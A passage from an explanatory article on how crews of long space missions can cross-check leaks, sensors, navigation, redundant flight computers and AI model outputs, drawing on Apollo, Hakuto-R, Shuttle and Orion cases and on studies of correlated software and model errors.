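A hole that small is not an emergency in itself. Even the 1-millimetre hole would take about 15 hours to bring the cabin down to 70,000 pascals, roughly the pressure on a 3,000-metre mountain, if nothing replaced the lost air. A crew about to leave Earth's neighbourhood would want to rule out both fast and slow leaks, but a short test can only rule out one that would hurt them within hours. A smaller leak that would slowly empty the gas tanks over a three-year voyage could go undetected.

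An AI assistant could do this arithmetic, but with a printed card the crew wouldn't have to wonder whether the assistant used the right formula. Near sea-level pressure, each degree of warming or cooling changes cabin pressure by about 343 pascals.

### Balancing gas, heat and propellant

Most ships have a regulator that adds gas whenever the cabin pressure drops. With the regulator working, a real leak may not change the cabin pressure at all. The loss shows up in the supply tanks instead, and the crew can find it by keeping accounts:

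*gas supplied = gas the crew used + gas leaked + gas gained by the cabin*

A 1-millimetre hole loses almost 14 kilograms of air a day. Four people need only 3.3 kilograms a day from the tanks, so if the tanks lose 17 kilograms while the cabin pressure stays level, gas is escaping somewhere, whether or not the leak alarm sounds. A loss of only 3.3 kilograms at level pressure means the cabin doesn't have a leak close to that size.

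The same reasoning works for carbon dioxide. Each person breathes out about a kilogram a day. In a ship with 140 cubic metres of air and no working scrubber, four people would raise the level by about half a millimetre of mercury an hour, the rate the checking plan assumed. If the displayed level climbs by 2 millimetres an hour, the crew's breath cannot account for it. The sensor may be faulty, or something else, such as a fire, may be producing the gas. If the crew knows the scrubber is off and the displayed level doesn't change, the sensor is probably stuck.

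Heat has to balance as well. If equipment puts 2 kilowatts of heat into a water loop that carries 3 kilograms of water a minute, the water should leave about 9.6 °C warmer than it arrived. If the display shows a difference of 3 °C, the flow, the power or one of the temperatures is wrong, or some of the heat is going elsewhere. The balance doesn't identify the cause, but it narrows down what the crew needs to measure.

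An engine burn allows a rougher check. The gain in speed is the thrust multiplied by the time and divided by the ship's mass. NASA gives the thrust of Orion's main engine as up to 6,000 pounds, or about 26,700 newtons, and the burn towards the Moon lasted 350 seconds. With an assumed average mass of 25 tonnes, the ship should have gained about 374 metres a second. Aviation Week gives 1,275 feet a second, or 389 metres a second, which is about 4 per cent more. With a stopwatch and a known thrust, the crew can therefore detect an engine that stopped a minute early, but not a 1 per cent error in the speed gained, though that would be nearly 4 metres a second and could carry the ship more than 30,000 kilometres off course in a hundred days.

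Artemis II's crew used a simpler argument of this kind during their night-time propellant alert. The written procedure would have closed the propellant lines. According to C5N's *Los astronautas de Artemis confesaron el momento más dramático*, Wiseman said on American television that the crew waited because the warning kept going on and off, while a real leak would normally keep it on. This reasoning is partly sound, since escaped propellant does not come back. But a small leak can also make an alarm go on and off if the measured value hovers around the alarm limit, so the amount of propellant left in the tanks is better evidence.

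### When instruments drift together

A balance is only as accurate as its measurements, and sensors drift, meaning that their readings move slowly away from the true values as parts age. If a tank gauge drifts down by half a kilogram over a month, the balance will show a leak that doesn't exist, and if it drifts up by the same amount, it will hide a real leak of that size.

The crew should keep the original starting figures rather than have the software reset the balance to zero every day to adjust for drift. A daily reset would remove the false leaks, but it would also hide every slow real one, because a slow leak and a drifting gauge look the same over a single day.

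Comparing sensors does not always reveal drift. Two carbon dioxide sensors of the same model and age, in the same cabin air, may well drift in the same direction at the same rate. Their readings would then match for the whole voyage, even though both were wrong for most of it.

A bad reference can cause the same error in instruments of different designs. Technicians calibrate gas sensors with bottled gas of known concentration. Suppose the label on a bottle gives a carbon dioxide level of 4 millimetres of mercury, but the true level is 5. Technicians use the bottle to adjust the ship's sensor and the battery-powered monitor until both read 4. Both instruments will then read a fifth too low, so when the gas reaches a danger limit of, say, 8 millimetres, both will show 6.4. The monitor has its own battery, electronics and screen, but it fails the independence test because it was calibrated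 with the same bottle as the ship's sensor.

The gas balance might not catch this mistake either. The displayed level would rise a fifth too slowly, but people produce much more carbon dioxide when they exercise than when they sleep, and that variation could easily mask an error of a fifth. Air passed through an absorber to remove all its carbon dioxide gives a true zero, but a zero test will not show a fault that makes every reading a fifth too low. To catch the mistake, the crew keeps a second bottle from a different supplier for comparison.

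Some quantities have natural reference points that don't depend on a supplier's label. A slurry of ice and pure water is at 0 °C at ordinary cabin pressure, so a crew can check a thermometer with a drinks pouch and a freezer. If the crew can open a pressure sensor to space, it should read zero while open. Each test checks only one point on the scale, but the crew can repeat it at any time.

### Sighting stars, the Sun and horizons

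Navigation has the best independent references, because nothing on board can disturb the stars. A navigator needs to know which way the ship is pointing, where it is and how fast it is moving.

A ship tracks its orientation with gyroscopes, which measure every turn it makes. The computer adds these turns to a known starting orientation. Small errors accumulate, and if the starting orientation is wrong, every later one is wrong too. To correct this, the navigator uses a telescope to sight two stars in different parts of the sky. One star is not enough because the ship could be rolled to any angle around the line of sight.

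The two stars also provide a check on the navigator. The angle between them is known from the star catalogue and is practically the same from anywhere in the solar system. If the measured angle doesn't match, the navigator has sighted the wrong star or measured badly. Apollo's computer displayed the difference between the measured and catalogue angles for this purpose, and astronauts hoped it would be zero.

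Finding the ship's position takes something closer than the stars. The navigator measures the angle between a star and the edge, or horizon, of a planet or the Moon. That angle changes as the ship moves, so each measurement rules out most of the places where the ship could be, and sightings with several stars narrow down the direction of the planet. Its apparent size then gives the distance:

*distance from the centre = radius ÷ sine of half the apparent width*

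These measurements vary in quality. The table gives the resulting errors near Earth for sightings accurate to 10 arcseconds, about what designers expected of Apollo's built-in sextant, and for sightings accurate to 1 arcminute (60 arcseconds, or a sixtieth of a degree).

| Error in the angle | Distance from Earth | Sideways error in position | Error in distance, from Earth's apparent size |
|---|---|---|---|
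| 10 arcseconds | 50,000 km | 2.4 km | 19 km |
| 10 arcseconds | 300,000 km | 15 km | 680 km |
| 1 arcminute | 50,000 km | 15 km | 110 km |
| 1 arcminute | 300,000 km | 87 km | 4,100 km |

Sightings are poor halfway to Mars and improve as the ship approaches a planet, when a crew most needs them. At 100 million kilometres from the sighted planet, a 10-arcsecond error amounts to nearly 5,000 kilometres. That is accurate enough to show that the computer has the course completely wrong, but far too coarse to replace radio tracking from Earth. At 100,000 kilometres from Mars, the same error is only 5 kilometres, but a ship approaching at 5 kilometres a second would arrive in less than six hours, and the later the crew corrects course, the more propellant the ship needs.

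A crew that compares two positions must know how far apart they may reasonably be. Mission control had told the Artemis II crew that their maximum distance from Earth would be 219,667 nautical miles, about 406,800 kilometres. When Wiseman saw the display pass that number and reach 219,669, he began to fear that they had gone too far to return. Three minutes later the number started to fall, according to Geo News' *NASA astronaut reveals terrifying moment* (2026). The two-mile difference was about one part in 110,000. If mission control had included a margin of even ten miles, he would have had no reason to worry.

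### Apollo 8 and Apollo 13

On the way home from the Moon in December 1968, Jim Lovell was taking star sightings on Apollo 8. He meant to enter star 01 but selected program 01, which prepared the computer for launch. The program overwrote part of the memory, so the spacecraft lost its alignment and the computer's data placed it on the launch pad in Florida.

The computer was still working and had carried out a valid command, so a second identical computer with the same command would have given the same result. Lovell used the stars, which the command had not affected. He found Rigel and Sirius, lined the spacecraft up on them and worked out the correct orientation in about ten minutes. He needed another quarter of an hour to enter the figures and restore the alignment.

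Lovell had to do something similar on Apollo 13 in April 1970, with much more at stake. After an oxygen tank exploded, the crew moved into the lunar module to use its engine and supplies. Before they shut down the command module, Lovell copied its alignment to the lunar module, converting the angles by hand, and asked Houston to check his arithmetic. He could not then confirm the result with stars, because the ship was surrounded by thousands of pieces of sunlit debris from the explosion that looked like stars.

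The Sun was the one star the crew could not mistake, so controllers used it to check the lunar module's alignment. They had the module's computer turn the ship until its telescope should have pointed at the Sun. They would accept the alignment for the engine burn to speed the crew home if it was accurate to within one degree. Fred Haise looked through the telescope and found the Sun's edge within that limit.

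An accuracy of one degree is 360 times coarser than that of Apollo's sextant, but it was enough for that burn. Like any single sighting, the check could not detect an error that was only a roll around the line of sight, because the Sun would still have appeared in the right place.

The crew later had to make a short course correction with the guidance system switched off to save power. Lovell kept the ship steady by keeping the line between day and night on Earth aligned with the marks in a window sight, with the Sun as a second reference. Jack Swigert timed the 14-second burn with his wristwatch. The crew could therefore aim and time the burn without the computer, but they still depended on Houston for its direction and length. A Mars crew would need to have those figures ready in advance or calculate them on board.

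### Orion's camera and a hand-held sextant

Orion automates the horizon sighting. A camera photographs Earth or the Moon, and software finds the edge of the disc, then uses its centre to work out the direction and its size to work out the distance. NASA tested the system on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 so that a later crew could navigate home if it lost contact with the ground. The errors follow the same geometry as those in the table. If the software can place the edge and centre to within 10 arcseconds at 300,000 kilometres from Earth, the position error is about 15 kilometres sideways and several hundred kilometres in distance. The software combines many pictures to reduce these errors.

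The camera is independent of the radio link, so it is a good check on navigation data from Earth. It is a much weaker check on the ship's own computer, because its pictures depend on Orion's power, software and displays. A hand-held sextant needs none of these. It is a small telescope with a movable mirror. The navigator moves the mirror until two objects line up in the eyepiece, then reads the angle between them from a scale.

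In 2018 the German astronaut Alexander Gerst tested a hand-held sextant on the ISS. NASA wanted to know whether an astronaut floating at a window could hold the instrument steady enough, and how much the window glass would bend the light. Pairs of stars are ideal for such a trial because the measured angle between them can be checked against the catalogue. A good marine sextant has a scale marked to 0.2 arcminutes (12 arcseconds) or finer, but a floating observer, a thick window and a bright planet with a blurred edge all add to the error. The 1-arcminute rows of the table use a cautious figure for planning.

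A sextant with errors of that size is useful for settling disagreements about the ship's position, but it cannot guide the ship into orbit around Mars. If the computer and the figures from Earth give positions 50,000 kilometres apart, a few sightings may be enough to choose between them. The sightings share only the star catalogue and the tables of planetary positions with the other two methods, and the crew can carry both on paper.

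### A correct reading that software rejected

An independent measurement does not help if the ship's computer discards it. In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land an uncrewed craft, Hakuto-R, on the Moon. The lander's radar altimeter measured its height above the ground directly, and its computer also estimated the height from the craft's motion. To protect against a broken sensor, the software used a plausibility filter that discarded any altimeter reading too far from the estimate.

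On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The altimeter reading correctly jumped by the same amount, but the filter treated the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altimeter from then on. After that, the computer had only its own estimate of altitude. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It went on descending slowly on its engine until it ran out of propellant, then fell and crashed.

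ispace traced the error to its planning. It had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations had not properly covered the terrain on the new approach. The filter's limit suited the ground that engineers had tested it on.

The altimeter would have easily passed the independence test. It used radar while the estimate relied on the craft's own motion, so a large gap between their heights was a sign that one was wrong. The filter's rule was always to treat the altimeter as faulty. A better rule would have kept checking the readings after the jump. A broken altimeter is unlikely to produce heights that fall at exactly the craft's descent speed, so about ten seconds of such readings would have pointed to a working altimeter and a wrong estimate. The computer could also have compared the jump with a map, which showed the crater rim.

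Designers of a crewed ship can have the display keep showing readings that the software rejects, labelled as rejected and with the reason. During a landing, the crew could then look out of the window and see whether the ground was a few metres or 5 kilometres below them, which was not possible on the uncrewed Hakuto-R.

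## Comparing redundant flight computers

During docking, a crew has no time to read a gauge or sight a star, so the vehicle has to stop a wrong command. To do this, it runs the same calculation on several computers and compares the results. The comparison detects a single computer whose result differs from the rest, but not an error they all make. Engineers have argued for forty years about how often such shared errors occur.

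### Three ways to compare outputs

In majority voting, three or more computers work on the same problem, and a device called a voter passes on the most common result. Suppose three computers each calculate whether a thruster valve should be open. Two send "open" and one sends "closed", so the valve opens without anyone first having to work out what went wrong with the third computer.

The voter can also fail, so designers often place the vote as close as possible to the moving part. On the Space Shuttle, four computer channels drove four small valves on the same actuator, the device that moved a wing flap or the rudder. If one channel pushed the wrong way, the other three overpowered it.

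Voting works well for outputs that should match exactly, but sensor readings rarely do. For these, the ship can use mid-value selection, which takes the middle of three readings. If three altimeters read 1,498, 1,502 and 2,900 metres, the computer uses 1,502. The average, 1,967, would be wrong by hundreds of metres. If the faulty altimeter reads 1,500 instead, the computer may use that reading, but this does no harm because it lies between two good ones.

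A self-checking pair consists of two processors that run the same program on the same inputs. A circuit compares their results and blocks the output if they differ, because the comparison cannot show which processor is wrong.

| Method | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | A wrong or missing output from one computer | The same wrong output from two computers |
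| Middle of three readings | One reading that is far too high or too low | Two readings that are wrong in the same direction |
| Self-checking pair | A wrong result from one processor | The same wrong result from both processors |

None of these methods corrects bad information that reaches every computer. In the 2015 ammonia alarm, even three perfect computers voting on the faulty data unit's signals would all have reported a leak.

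### Making the computers agree on their inputs

Hodson and colleagues describe a lander with three laser altimeters. Each altimeter feeds its own interface unit, which packages the reading and sends it to all three flight computers. The computers then run a two-round exchange to make sure they hold identical data before each one selects the middle value.

The exchange is needed even though the middle value is safe, because without it the computers can select different middle values. Suppose the lander must release its parachute below 1,500 metres. Two altimeters read 1,498 and 1,502. The third interface unit is faulty and sends 900 to computer 1 but 2,900 to computers 2 and 3. The middle value is 1,498 for computer 1, which commands the release, and 1,502 for the other two, which do not. All three computers are healthy and used a good reading, yet their commands differ. A voter would identify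 computer 1 as faulty, although the fault is in the interface unit.

In the simplest form of the exchange, the interface unit sends its reading to every computer in the first round. In the second round, each computer forwards what it received to the other two. All three now hold the same three reports from the faulty unit, 900, 2,900 and 2,900, and take the majority, 2,900. Although this reading is wrong, all three computers use it, so each selects 1,502 as the middle value and none releases the parachute yet. If the unit had sent three different numbers, the computers would have found no majority and could all have discarded the reading.

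### Byzantine failures

A Byzantine failure is a fault that looks different to different receivers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. In a spacecraft, something as ordinary as a weak transmitter can cause such a failure. Loveless, Fidi and Wernitznigg (2017), in *A Proposed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Voting Architecture Using Time-Triggered Ethernet*, explain that a signal stuck between "0" and "1" can register as "0" in one receiver and "1" in another. A message that arrives slightly early or late can also reach some computers and miss others. Satellite designers often accept this risk because it may lead only to a missed photograph, but a crewed ship has to tolerate such faults.

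Three computers cannot always agree on a number when one of them is faulty. Suppose computer A has to share a number with B and C, but A is faulty and sends 5 to B and 8 to C. When B and C compare what they received, B has a 5 from A and a message from C that A sent 8. B cannot determine whether A sent two different numbers or C misreported the one it received.

Suppose computer A is faulty and sends 5 to B and 8 to C, which then report to each other what they received. B would receive the same messages if A were healthy and had sent 5 to both, and C were faulty and had changed the number to 8. In that second case B must use 5, because a healthy computer sent it. Since B cannot tell the two cases apart, it must use 5 in both. By the same reasoning, C must use 8 when A is faulty, so the two healthy computers end up with different numbers. A fourth computer solves the problem by providing a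 third report, which either gives the healthy computers a majority or shows all of them that there isn't one.

Lamport and his colleagues proved the general rule:

*participants needed = 3 × number of faulty participants + 1*

Tolerating one Byzantine fault requires four participants, and tolerating two requires seven. The lander has only three flight computers, but it can tolerate one such fault in sharing altimeter readings because the interface unit that sends each reading counts as the fourth participant. If one flight computer had to share a value of its own with the other two, there would be only three participants, which is too few.

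The rule assumes that a faulty participant can forward a false message that looks genuine. Loveless and colleagues avoid the need for a fourth processor by sending messages through network switches that may lose a message but, by design, cannot create a false one or alter one undetectably. They estimate that this protection would fail only if two faults coincided in a switch, which would happen about once in a trillion hours. They calculated this by multiplying two one-in-a-million chances, which is valid only if the faults are independent.

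### Orion's four modules

In the Artemis program, the Space Launch System rocket handles Byzantine faults by voting, according to NASA's *There's A Traitor Among Us*, while the Orion capsule relies on self-checking pairs.

On Artemis II, Orion carried two vehicle management computers with two flight computer modules in each. Every module is a self-checking pair of processors, so eight processors ran the flight software at once. According to Logan Kugler's article in *Communications of the ACM*, excerpted in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), the spacecraft ranks the modules by priority and uses the output of the first one that is still sending. Lockheed Martin's *Backup Systems are Crucial to a Safe and Successful Orion Mission* gives a different rule, in which the spacecraft acts on whichever command arrives first. Both rules work only if every module that is still sending output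 is correct.

Orion needs only one healthy module and does not count votes among its modules, although the headline of TechRadar's *We can lose three computers and still ride through* describes the computers as voting on every move. A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026) quotes a claim from Kugler's article that Orion could lose three modules in 22 seconds and continue safely on the fourth. A module also needs 22 seconds to restart and rejoin the others, so the claim covers a case in which none of the three has yet come back.

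The pairs are very good at catching random hardware faults. Hodson and colleagues give an accepted figure of about one in a trillion per hour for the chance that a true self-checking pair sends out an undetected error. But the comparison cannot catch a flaw in the program that all eight processors share, because both halves of every pair can calculate the same wrong command.

Orion carries a backup computer in case the primary system fails. The backup has different hardware, a different operating system, and separate, simpler software. It stays switched on during flight, ready to take over, and NASA says it can complete an engine burn or a re-entry without the primary system. Both systems depend on some of the same equipment, including the sensors and the power supply.

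### The Shuttle's four computers and a backup

The Space Shuttle also had four primary computers and a backup, but they worked differently. During launch and re-entry, the four primary computers ran the same program, written by IBM, and compared their results. Each computer lacked a duplicate processor to check its results, so the Shuttle relied on comparisons between computers to catch errors. The fifth computer ran a separate program, written by Rockwell. The commander or pilot could put it in control by pressing a button on the hand controller.

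The Shuttle's backup computer ran different software from the other four but was the same model, so a hardware defect in that model could affect all five. In December 1983, hours before Columbia was due to land from STS-9, one of its primary computers failed as the thrusters fired. A second failed a few minutes later. The crew let the orbiter drift and delayed the landing by nearly eight hours while they and ground controllers worked on the problem. They restarted one of the two computers, but it failed again at touchdown.

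Investigators found loose particles of solder inside the failed computers. The computers had identical parts and went through the same jolts, which made two failures within minutes much more likely than if each computer had a small, independent chance of failing. Even a flawless backup program could have stopped for the same reason. Orion reduces this risk by running its backup on a different machine.

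### The arithmetic of two out of three

Let *r* be the chance that one computer works throughout a flight. A voting system of three works if all three computers work, which has a chance of *r*³, or if exactly two do. There are three ways to choose the computer that fails, so the chance of exactly two working is 3*r*²(1 − *r*). Adding these gives:

*chance that at least two work = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³*

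Subtracting *r* shows how much better this is than one computer:

*gain from voting = r(1 − r)(2r − 1)*

The last factor is negative when *r* is below 0.5, so voting then lowers reliability. If each computer is more likely to fail than to work, a majority is even less likely to work than a single computer.

| Chance that one computer works | Chance that at least two of three work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% |
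| 90% | 97.2% |
| 70% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% |

A computer that is reliable on a short mission can be more likely than not to fail on a long one. Suppose a computer fails at random about once in 20 years. Over a three-year voyage, it has an 86 per cent chance of surviving, and three voting computers have a 95 per cent chance of keeping their majority. If each computer fails about once in four years, the chances fall to 47 per cent for one computer and 46 per cent for three. A Mars ship therefore needs computers that can restart after a fault, or spares that the crew can install.

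The formula also assumes that the voter never fails and that failures are independent. The second assumption matters more. Suppose each computer has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and a tenth of that comes from faults that would stop all three at once, such as a shared program flaw. The shared part is 0.1 per cent, and voting does nothing to reduce it. The independent part is 0.9 per cent for each computer, and the chance that at least two fail this way is:

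*3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ = 0.00024, or about 0.024 per cent*

The system therefore fails about 0.124 per cent of the time, and the shared faults cause four-fifths of those failures. If all the faults were independent, it would fail only 0.03 per cent of the time.

Adding two more computers and requiring three of the five to work would nearly eliminate the independent part, but the total would only fall to about 0.101 per cent. Halving the shared part while keeping three computers would lower the total to 0.074 per cent. Published estimates of the shared fraction, which engineers call the beta factor, range from about 7 to 40 per cent, so the tenth used in this example is near the low end.

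A backup computer can take over only if something detects that the primary has failed. Hodson and colleagues compare two models of a system with a primary computer and a backup. The model in which the backup takes over after every failure predicts 62 per cent higher reliability over a year than the one that allows for undetected failures. Engineers usually assume that built-in self-tests and watchdog timers, which restart a computer that stops responding, catch fewer than half of all faults.

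### Whether separate programmers make separate mistakes

A backup with its own software is most useful if its flaws are unrelated to the primary's. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to achieve this through N-version programming. They would give the same specification to several teams that did not communicate with one another, then run all the resulting programs together and take a vote on their outputs.

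*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that examined radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared every answer with that of a carefully checked reference program. They estimated that a million cases this unusual would arise in about 20 years of real use.

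Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

The students had not copied from one another. The shared failures analysed involved programs from both universities, and about half of all the faults affected more than one program. Some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle can be either zero or 180 degrees when the points are in line, but these students allowed for only one of the two. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers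 round their numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes on the same parts.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. It also points out that the critics had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. A later NASA experiment tested this with 20 programs from four universities, and again found that the failures were not independent.

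Les Hatton made a stronger case for diverse software in 1997, arguing that three ordinary programs can be more reliable than one excellent program even if they share some mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini checked his argument against the data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote of three programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program, on average. This is a large improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

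Littlewood and colleagues also looked at the NASA data, where the improvement ranged from about 2 to 64 times depending on the conditions. Hatton expected better programs to benefit more from voting. The data from Knight and Leveson's experiment generally fitted this, but the NASA data showed the opposite. An engineer therefore cannot predict how much a second or third program will help.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In 429 of a million cases, at least two of these 48 failed together, compared with about 115 cases expected. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

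Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and two other programs can easily outvote a program like that. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it. Nearly a third of the possible groups still failed on some cases, and the worst group failed on 419.

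Both experiments used one small program, and flight software is far larger. No experiment is likely to establish whether two programs on a real spacecraft would fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot demonstrate independence at the level of reliability such systems need. Airliners, for example, must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. The evidence supports carrying a backup like Orion's, but it does not justify multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

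### Falling silent has a price

Orion's processor pairs trade some availability for integrity. Suppose each processor has a 1 per cent chance of failing during part of a flight, and failures are independent. A single processor may then send a wrong command 1 per cent of the time. A pair sends one only if both processors fail in the same way, which happens less than 0.01 per cent of the time. But the pair falls silent if either processor fails, which happens nearly 2 per cent of the time. The chance that all four pairs fall silent is about one in six million, provided that nothing affects them all.

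Flight computers that stop sending commands when they disagree are safe only if something else can take over or the vehicle can stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps, and the pilots could still land. But a spacecraft cannot safely stop its engine halfway through the burn that puts it into orbit around Mars, because it may then fly past the planet.

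Comparison can also stop computers that are working. NASA postponed the first Shuttle launch from 10 to 12 April 1981 because the backup computer could not synchronise with the four primary ones. A small timing error had put the primary set out of step. The error had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing when the computers started up. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a difference between computers to allow, and for how long.

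### What the crew sees when a computer drops out

On the Shuttle, a grid of lights showed the crew which computer had voted against which. If two or more computers voted against the same one, that computer lit a yellow light and set off an alarm, and the crew could switch the computer off. Each computer lost left fewer to vote, which made the next disagreement harder to resolve.

| Computers left | A group that votes | Orion's self-checking modules |
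|---|---|---|
| Four or three | The majority overrules one wrong computer | A faulty module falls silent |
| Two | A disagreement shows that one is wrong, but not which | A faulty module falls silent |
| One | The computer has nothing to compare itself with | The module still checks itself |
| None | The backup takes over | The backup takes over |

Orion's crew has less to decide because a module is just as trustworthy when it is the only one still working. A module upset by radiation restarts by itself, so the crew can note which module it was and when it happened, then carry on.

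If the same module keeps dropping out, it probably has a damaged part, and the crew can treat it as lost when planning anything that depends on spares. Two modules that drop out together are more worrying, even if both come back. The crew should look for something they share, such as a power supply, a burst of radiation or a command that both had just received. If the crew can delay an irreversible step, such as an engine burn, they should do so until they know the cause.

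Orion's crew can fly the ship by hand at any time, but the hand controller sends its signals to the flight software, which then fires the thrusters. Manual control therefore requires at least one module or the backup to be working.

The displays are least helpful when all four modules are running but wrong. No module falls silent, so the status display shows no fault. The first sign may be a star in the wrong place in the window, or a burn that runs too long by the crew's own stopwatch. The crew then has to question four matching outputs, and may have to switch to the backup while the primary system still appears healthy.

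## Using a second AI model as a check

Two AI models trained on similar data can give the same wrong diagnosis, just as four flight computer modules running the same program can all send the same wrong command. If an AI assistant reports that a coolant pump has failed and a second model agrees, the pump may have failed, or both models may have learned the same mistake.

A crew can compare the assistant's answer with another one in three ways:

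| Comparison | What a difference reveals | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model again on the same input and compare the outputs bit for bit | A hardware error in one of the runs | A hardware error that affects both runs, and anything the model learned wrongly |
| Ask the same model several times and let chance vary its answers | An unstable answer | A mistake the model makes every time |
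| Ask a differently built model | A mistake that only one of the models learned | A mistake that both learned |

None of these comparisons will detect a false sensor reading if every run and every model receives it.

### How radiation changes an answer without a crash

A chip stores a model's parameters and intermediate results as bits, each a one or a zero. A charged particle that passes through the chip can flip a bit. The program usually crashes if the flip damages a memory address, but if it damages a number, the program may keep running and give a different answer, which engineers call silent data corruption.

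In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated such flips in six small language models running on a graphics processor (GPU). One flip turned a value of about 0.2 into a number 38 digits long, and the model's output changed without any warning. On average, 21.7 per cent of runs crashed or gave a changed output after a single flip, and 85.6 per cent did after eight. Flips in a number's low-order bits silently changed the output less than 1 per cent of the time, but a flip in the bit that most affects the number's size did so in up to 24 per cent of runs.

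Experiments with real particles show that such an error can last. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a small image-recognition computer in a proton beam and showed it the same ten pictures in random order. In one series of 100, it identified the first 61 correctly and then labelled the remaining 39 "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird. The program kept running at its normal speed, the error log was empty and the power readings looked normal. A scheduled reload ended the series, so nobody knows how long the fault would have lasted. The beam also interrupted the computer's work seven times, but these interruptions were easy to notice.

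That board's memory had no error correction, and a beam delivers particles much faster than space does, so the experiment shows how a computer can fail but not how often it would fail in space. The same is true of *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), in which a network that read handwritten digits abruptly lost accuracy in two of six four-hour runs.

The best estimate of how often radiation causes silent errors comes from Google. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested one of the company's AI chips with protons for *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They estimated about one silent error in 3 million inferences (single uses of a model) on a shielded satellite in low Earth orbit. They assumed one inference a second, so a chip that ran continuously would make an error every five or six weeks, and an answer that took 30 seconds would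 have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing one. Deep space has a different mix of particles, and a solar storm could cause many errors in a day. But even at a hundred times Google's rate, radiation would spoil only one such answer in a thousand, far fewer than a model is likely to get wrong by itself.

Experience in orbit provides little evidence so far. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports that operators found no corrupted files on a satellite's small NVIDIA computer after six or twelve months, but they never tested the GPU's calculations, and the computer was off most of the time.

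### Rerunning the model exactly

If a particle disturbs only one of two runs, the outputs will probably differ, and a third run will usually show which was wrong. However, a flipped bit in the stored parameters stays there until someone reloads the model, so both runs will use it. A rerun during the "bird" series would probably have given "bird" again. The crew should therefore reload the model from a verified copy before the second run, or do that run on another computer.

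The crew can also keep a test question whose exact output was recorded before launch. In the proton experiment, one picture of a ship would have exposed the fault. Without such tests, corruption is difficult to recognise even on Earth. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, reports that hardware faults in GPUs used for training often look like software problems, and that the industry's standard tests miss some of them.

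Comparing outputs bit for bit only works if healthy hardware gives the same output every time, and language models often don't. Most models are designed to choose each next word partly at random, though the crew can turn this off or reuse the same random numbers. Rounding can also cause differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

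Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes. A server processes several people's requests together, and the number of requests affects how the GPU splits up its sums. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the usual remedy can slow a shared server, and one request that needed an exactly repeatable answer cut total output by 56 per cent. A crew of four can avoid most of this slowdown by having the computer process one request at a time.

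*Vosti* (2026) adds that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier text must also behave identically. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two versions of the software can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different outputs. Exact reruns therefore need matching chips and software. But matching chips, like the Shuttle's identical computers, may share a manufacturing defect.

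### Asking the same model several times

If the assistant is left to choose its words with some randomness, a crew can ask it the same question ten times. If the answers name four different causes for an alarm, the crew knows not to rely on any of them. If all ten answers match, that is much weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this with 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59. A standard formula converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent answers:

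*equivalent independent answers = number of answers ÷ (1 + (number of answers − 1) × correlation)*

Thirty answers from the same model provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about as much as 1.65. Asking again is an easy way to find an unstable answer, but getting the same answer again is little evidence that it is correct.

### What agreement between two models proves

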